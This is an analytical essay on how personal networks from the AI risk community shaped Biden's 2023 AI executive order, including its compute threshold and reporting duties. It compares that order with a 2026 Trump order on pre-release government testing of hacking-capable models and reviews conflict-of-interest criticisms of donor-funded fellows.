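There is no evidence that old colleagues put AI on the president's agenda in 2023, when ChatGPT had already put it there. The evidence is better on the narrower subject of computing hardware. The Washington Examiner quotes Semafor's description of Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the Biden administration's chip restrictions, which began in October 2022. If those restrictions made it easier to propose a reporting requirement for computing clusters a year later, Buchanan, a member of CSET's founding team, deserves some of the credit, although nobody involved has said so.

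The ties could also have led the White House to ask RAND for advice. RAND says that policymakers asked, but nobody has published who asked, or when. Alstott told ChinaTalk that his centre prepares for such requests by guessing what a policymaker will want to know in six months or six years and doing the work in advance, because analysis lowers the "activation energy" a policy needs. Around 2024, for example, he asked a team for a table of every step a president could take to increase the electricity supply without Congress, ranked by gigawatts. The table took about a year. A president could also impose a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act without Congress, and someone who had worked in the White House would know to look for such a step.

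The evidence is strongest for supplying text quickly, since reporters have described actual drafts. Dean Ball, who wrote most of President Trump's AI Action Plan in 2025, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that speed matters because a White House chief of staff can think about ten days ahead, and when such people need advice "they need it now". A think tank with paragraphs ready therefore has an advantage over one that offers to write a report. But Ball also said that outsiders' influence is limited, because agencies send in conflicting comments on a draft and whoever "holds the pen" decides between them. RAND never had that role for Biden's order.

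Ball worked in a different president's science office, which had 25 or 30 people, and he had heard that Biden's had about 150. A staff that large should have needed less help with drafting, unless few of them understood how companies train AI models.

Trust is the hardest of these effects to check. A busy official can't test a claim about 10^26 operations in an afternoon, but may know that the person making it was reliable two years ago. Ball said that influence depends much more on whether people want someone in the room than on that person's job title. In 2019, while justifying a $55 million grant, Open Philanthropy concluded from private conversations with unnamed defence and intelligence leaders that they found Matheny credible. No official has said that the White House accepted anything from RAND because it came from Matheny or Alstott.

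### Eric Schmidt's people in the same office

Other donors had people in the White House too. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an article for the privacy group EPIC, described the science office's links to Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Citing Politico, Winters wrote that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salary of Marc Aidinoff, who became the office's chief of staff, and had similar arrangements for other staff. The office's lawyers urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt Futures. Two more officials worked part-time at the Broad Institute, a biotechnology centre whose board Schmidt chaired.

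Schmidt's network overlapped with Matheny's because Schmidt chaired the national security commission on which Matheny sat, but the two networks had different goals. The commission mainly recommended more money for AI research so that America could compete with China. Schmidt and two of the commission's leaders later founded a group that published a blog post dismissing protective AI regulation as "FOMO" and "virtue signaling".

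Six months after Winters's article, the science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which called for that kind of protection. Schmidt had unusually good access to the office, yet it published something his own organisation would probably have mocked. He may not have tried to influence the *Blueprint*, which was nonbinding, and Winters didn't show that the staff in question worked on it. Still, the example is a good reason not to infer a policy's origins from who paid the staff. On the evidence so far, Alstott's drafts mattered more than any number of fellows would have, because they were about this order and arrived while officials were writing it.

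### Trump's order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409 is the closest thing to a test of the AI risk community's importance. Trump, whose advisers were hostile to effective altruism, signed it on 2 June 2026 after the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos.

Officials at first considered tougher measures. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models the way the government licenses medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. By May they had settled on a voluntary system in which developers would give the government access to powerful models 90 days before release. The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May.

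Trump called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) adds that some technology executives also objected, and that Trump hadn't much wanted to regulate AI in the first place.

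He signed a revised version 12 days later, without a ceremony. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency leads a secret test of models' hacking abilities, and its director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers can also help choose those partners, who get early access so that they can fix their own systems. Nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing.

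CSIS doubted that the order would change much, since five leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a developer could decline to take part. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, so the government's approach was not always voluntary in practice.

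Trump's order shows that a president without advisers from the AI risk community can still decide to examine powerful AI models. His drafters left out training compute, biological weapons, deception and reports on computing clusters. They kept only hacking, which Mythos had just made impossible to ignore. One could conclude that Biden's order would have looked much the same without Matheny and his colleagues.

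But the 2026 order is weak evidence on its own of what would have happened in 2023 without these relationships, because the AI risk community had already influenced the events behind it. Trump's order built on agreements made by the institute that Biden's administration had created, where Christiano had led the safety work. Anthropic's warning started the episode, and its chief executive had signed the statement on extinction. Trump's officials also had a working example of a model with alarming abilities, while Biden's mostly had predictions, and a secret test of hacking ability would have been much harder to design in 2023.

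The cancelled ceremony may be more useful as evidence about relationships. Sacks, a former official with no formal role, made one phone call, and the review period went from 90 days to 30. CSIS thought the cut was probably a compromise between factions, so Sacks doesn't deserve all the credit, but the episode still shows that former officials can affect an order from outside. However, Sacks was talking to the president, and there is no sign that anyone at RAND was.

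### Would there have been an order?

Imagining 2023 without the old relationships is different from imagining it without the entire AI risk community. In the first case, Matheny, Alstott and Buchanan would never have worked in the White House, but ChatGPT, the companies' promises and *Frontier AI Regulation* would all still have appeared. Critics and admirers tend to switch between the two cases, but removing the whole community makes a far larger difference.

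Biden would almost certainly have signed an order on AI even without the relationships built before 2023. He was alarmed, and his staff were already working hard on AI in June 2023, when Buchanan became special adviser. At most, the relationships mattered because experienced staff saved some time.

An order was still likely without the community. It would have covered powerful models in less detail, and fewer scientists would have warned the president about them, but the sections on jobs, privacy, housing and immigration didn't depend on those warnings. Trump's order is an imperfect comparison, but it suggests that some order was likely, since his staff wanted to regulate AI far less than Biden's did and still wrote one.

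### Would it have covered frontier models?

An order that didn't address the most powerful models is harder to rule out, but it would still have been unlikely if the only thing missing had been the relationships built before 2023. Officials turning the companies' July commitments into binding obligations would have wanted safety test results regardless of who advised them.

The White House would also have needed a legal way to get the companies' results. Matheny's proposal to use the Defense Production Act looks important here, but others could have suggested it too. The Commerce Department already had authority under the Act, and its officials knew they could send surveys to an industry. One of them might well have mentioned it when the White House asked what it could require without Congress. If nobody had, the order would have "encouraged" companies to share their results, as it encouraged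 DNA suppliers to screen their customers.

If these relationships affected any part of Section 4.2, it was probably the requirement to report on computing clusters, planned training runs and the ownership of model weights. The companies hadn't offered to provide this information, and the people who had publicly asked for it were mostly Matheny and Alstott. Without those relationships, the order could plausibly have required companies to share only test results on new models, leaving the government to rely on news reports for the rest.

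Without the AI risk community, the July commitments might not have mentioned self-replication, and the clause about deception would have had no obvious source. National security officials would still have worried about hacking and weapons. The resulting order might have resembled Trump's with biology added, perhaps with a legal duty instead of the invitation.

### Would the thresholds have been the same?

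It is easiest to imagine the order with different thresholds. The drafters could have borrowed the companies' wording and covered any model more powerful than those already available. They could have counted parameters, or named the companies that had to report. In theory they could also have used a capability test like the one in Trump's order, but in 2023 there was no agreed way to run one.

Compute had advantages over the alternatives, and a technically competent official might have chosen it without help. *Frontier AI Regulation* had also publicly suggested 10^26 operations. Relationships built before 2023 therefore probably made a compute threshold more likely without being essential to it. They explain the decision to count operations better than they explain the exact number.

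A threshold of 10^27 operations, instead of the order's 10^26, would not have covered Grok-3. California and New York later used 10^26 too, so a choice that a few people made in 2023 still determines which companies have to publish safety plans. Without the wider community, there would probably have been no threshold for them to copy, because almost nobody else had proposed regulating AI by counting operations.

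### Conflicts of interest and the backlash

Relying on a network like this also invited accusations of conflicts of interest. In letters to federal agencies in 2024, Cruz argued that fellows working under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act might be serving their funders rather than the public. He named Moskovitz, a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round. The Washington Examiner points out that this $124 million round took place in early 2021, around the time that Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. In 2025, after the order had been revoked, Moskovitz moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

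Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that CSET's donors weren't necessarily dictating anyone's opinions, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

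Buchanan has the stronger argument about money. The government paid for his work, and it is hard to see how requiring Anthropic to report on its training runs helped an Anthropic investor. Cruz's charge fits the chip export restrictions better, because Anthropic later lobbied to keep them, though many people with no stake in the company also wanted them. Buchanan's reply doesn't address the complaint about selection. Matheny had hired someone from the centre he had just been running, and a different official might have searched more widely.

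The fellowships raise a more serious problem, because they let a private donor pay for public work. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight told the Washington Examiner that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funders have an interest. Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for their views and leaves their work to the host office. A source close to the institute said the fellows disagree about effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic claims. This is reassuring about individual fellows, but a donor who chooses which subjects to fund still affects which experts an office can get for free. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI and biotechnology, so a congressman who wanted free help with another subject, such as tenant screening, would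 have had to find it elsewhere.

The political damage is harder to measure. Trump would very likely have revoked the order even if RAND had not been involved. The backlash may have done more damage afterwards. When the White House cancelled the May 2026 ceremony, a source told reporters that the new order was "just something doomers wanted", although it was voluntary and mostly about protecting the government's own computers. Not everyone on the right was so dismissive. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked the president that same month for mandatory testing of advanced models.

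Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Trump's order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). The voluntary version restored much less than Biden's order had required. Hostility to the people behind the earlier rules may be part of the reason, but Sacks's stated objections were about licensing and China, and he could have raised them against a policy from anyone.
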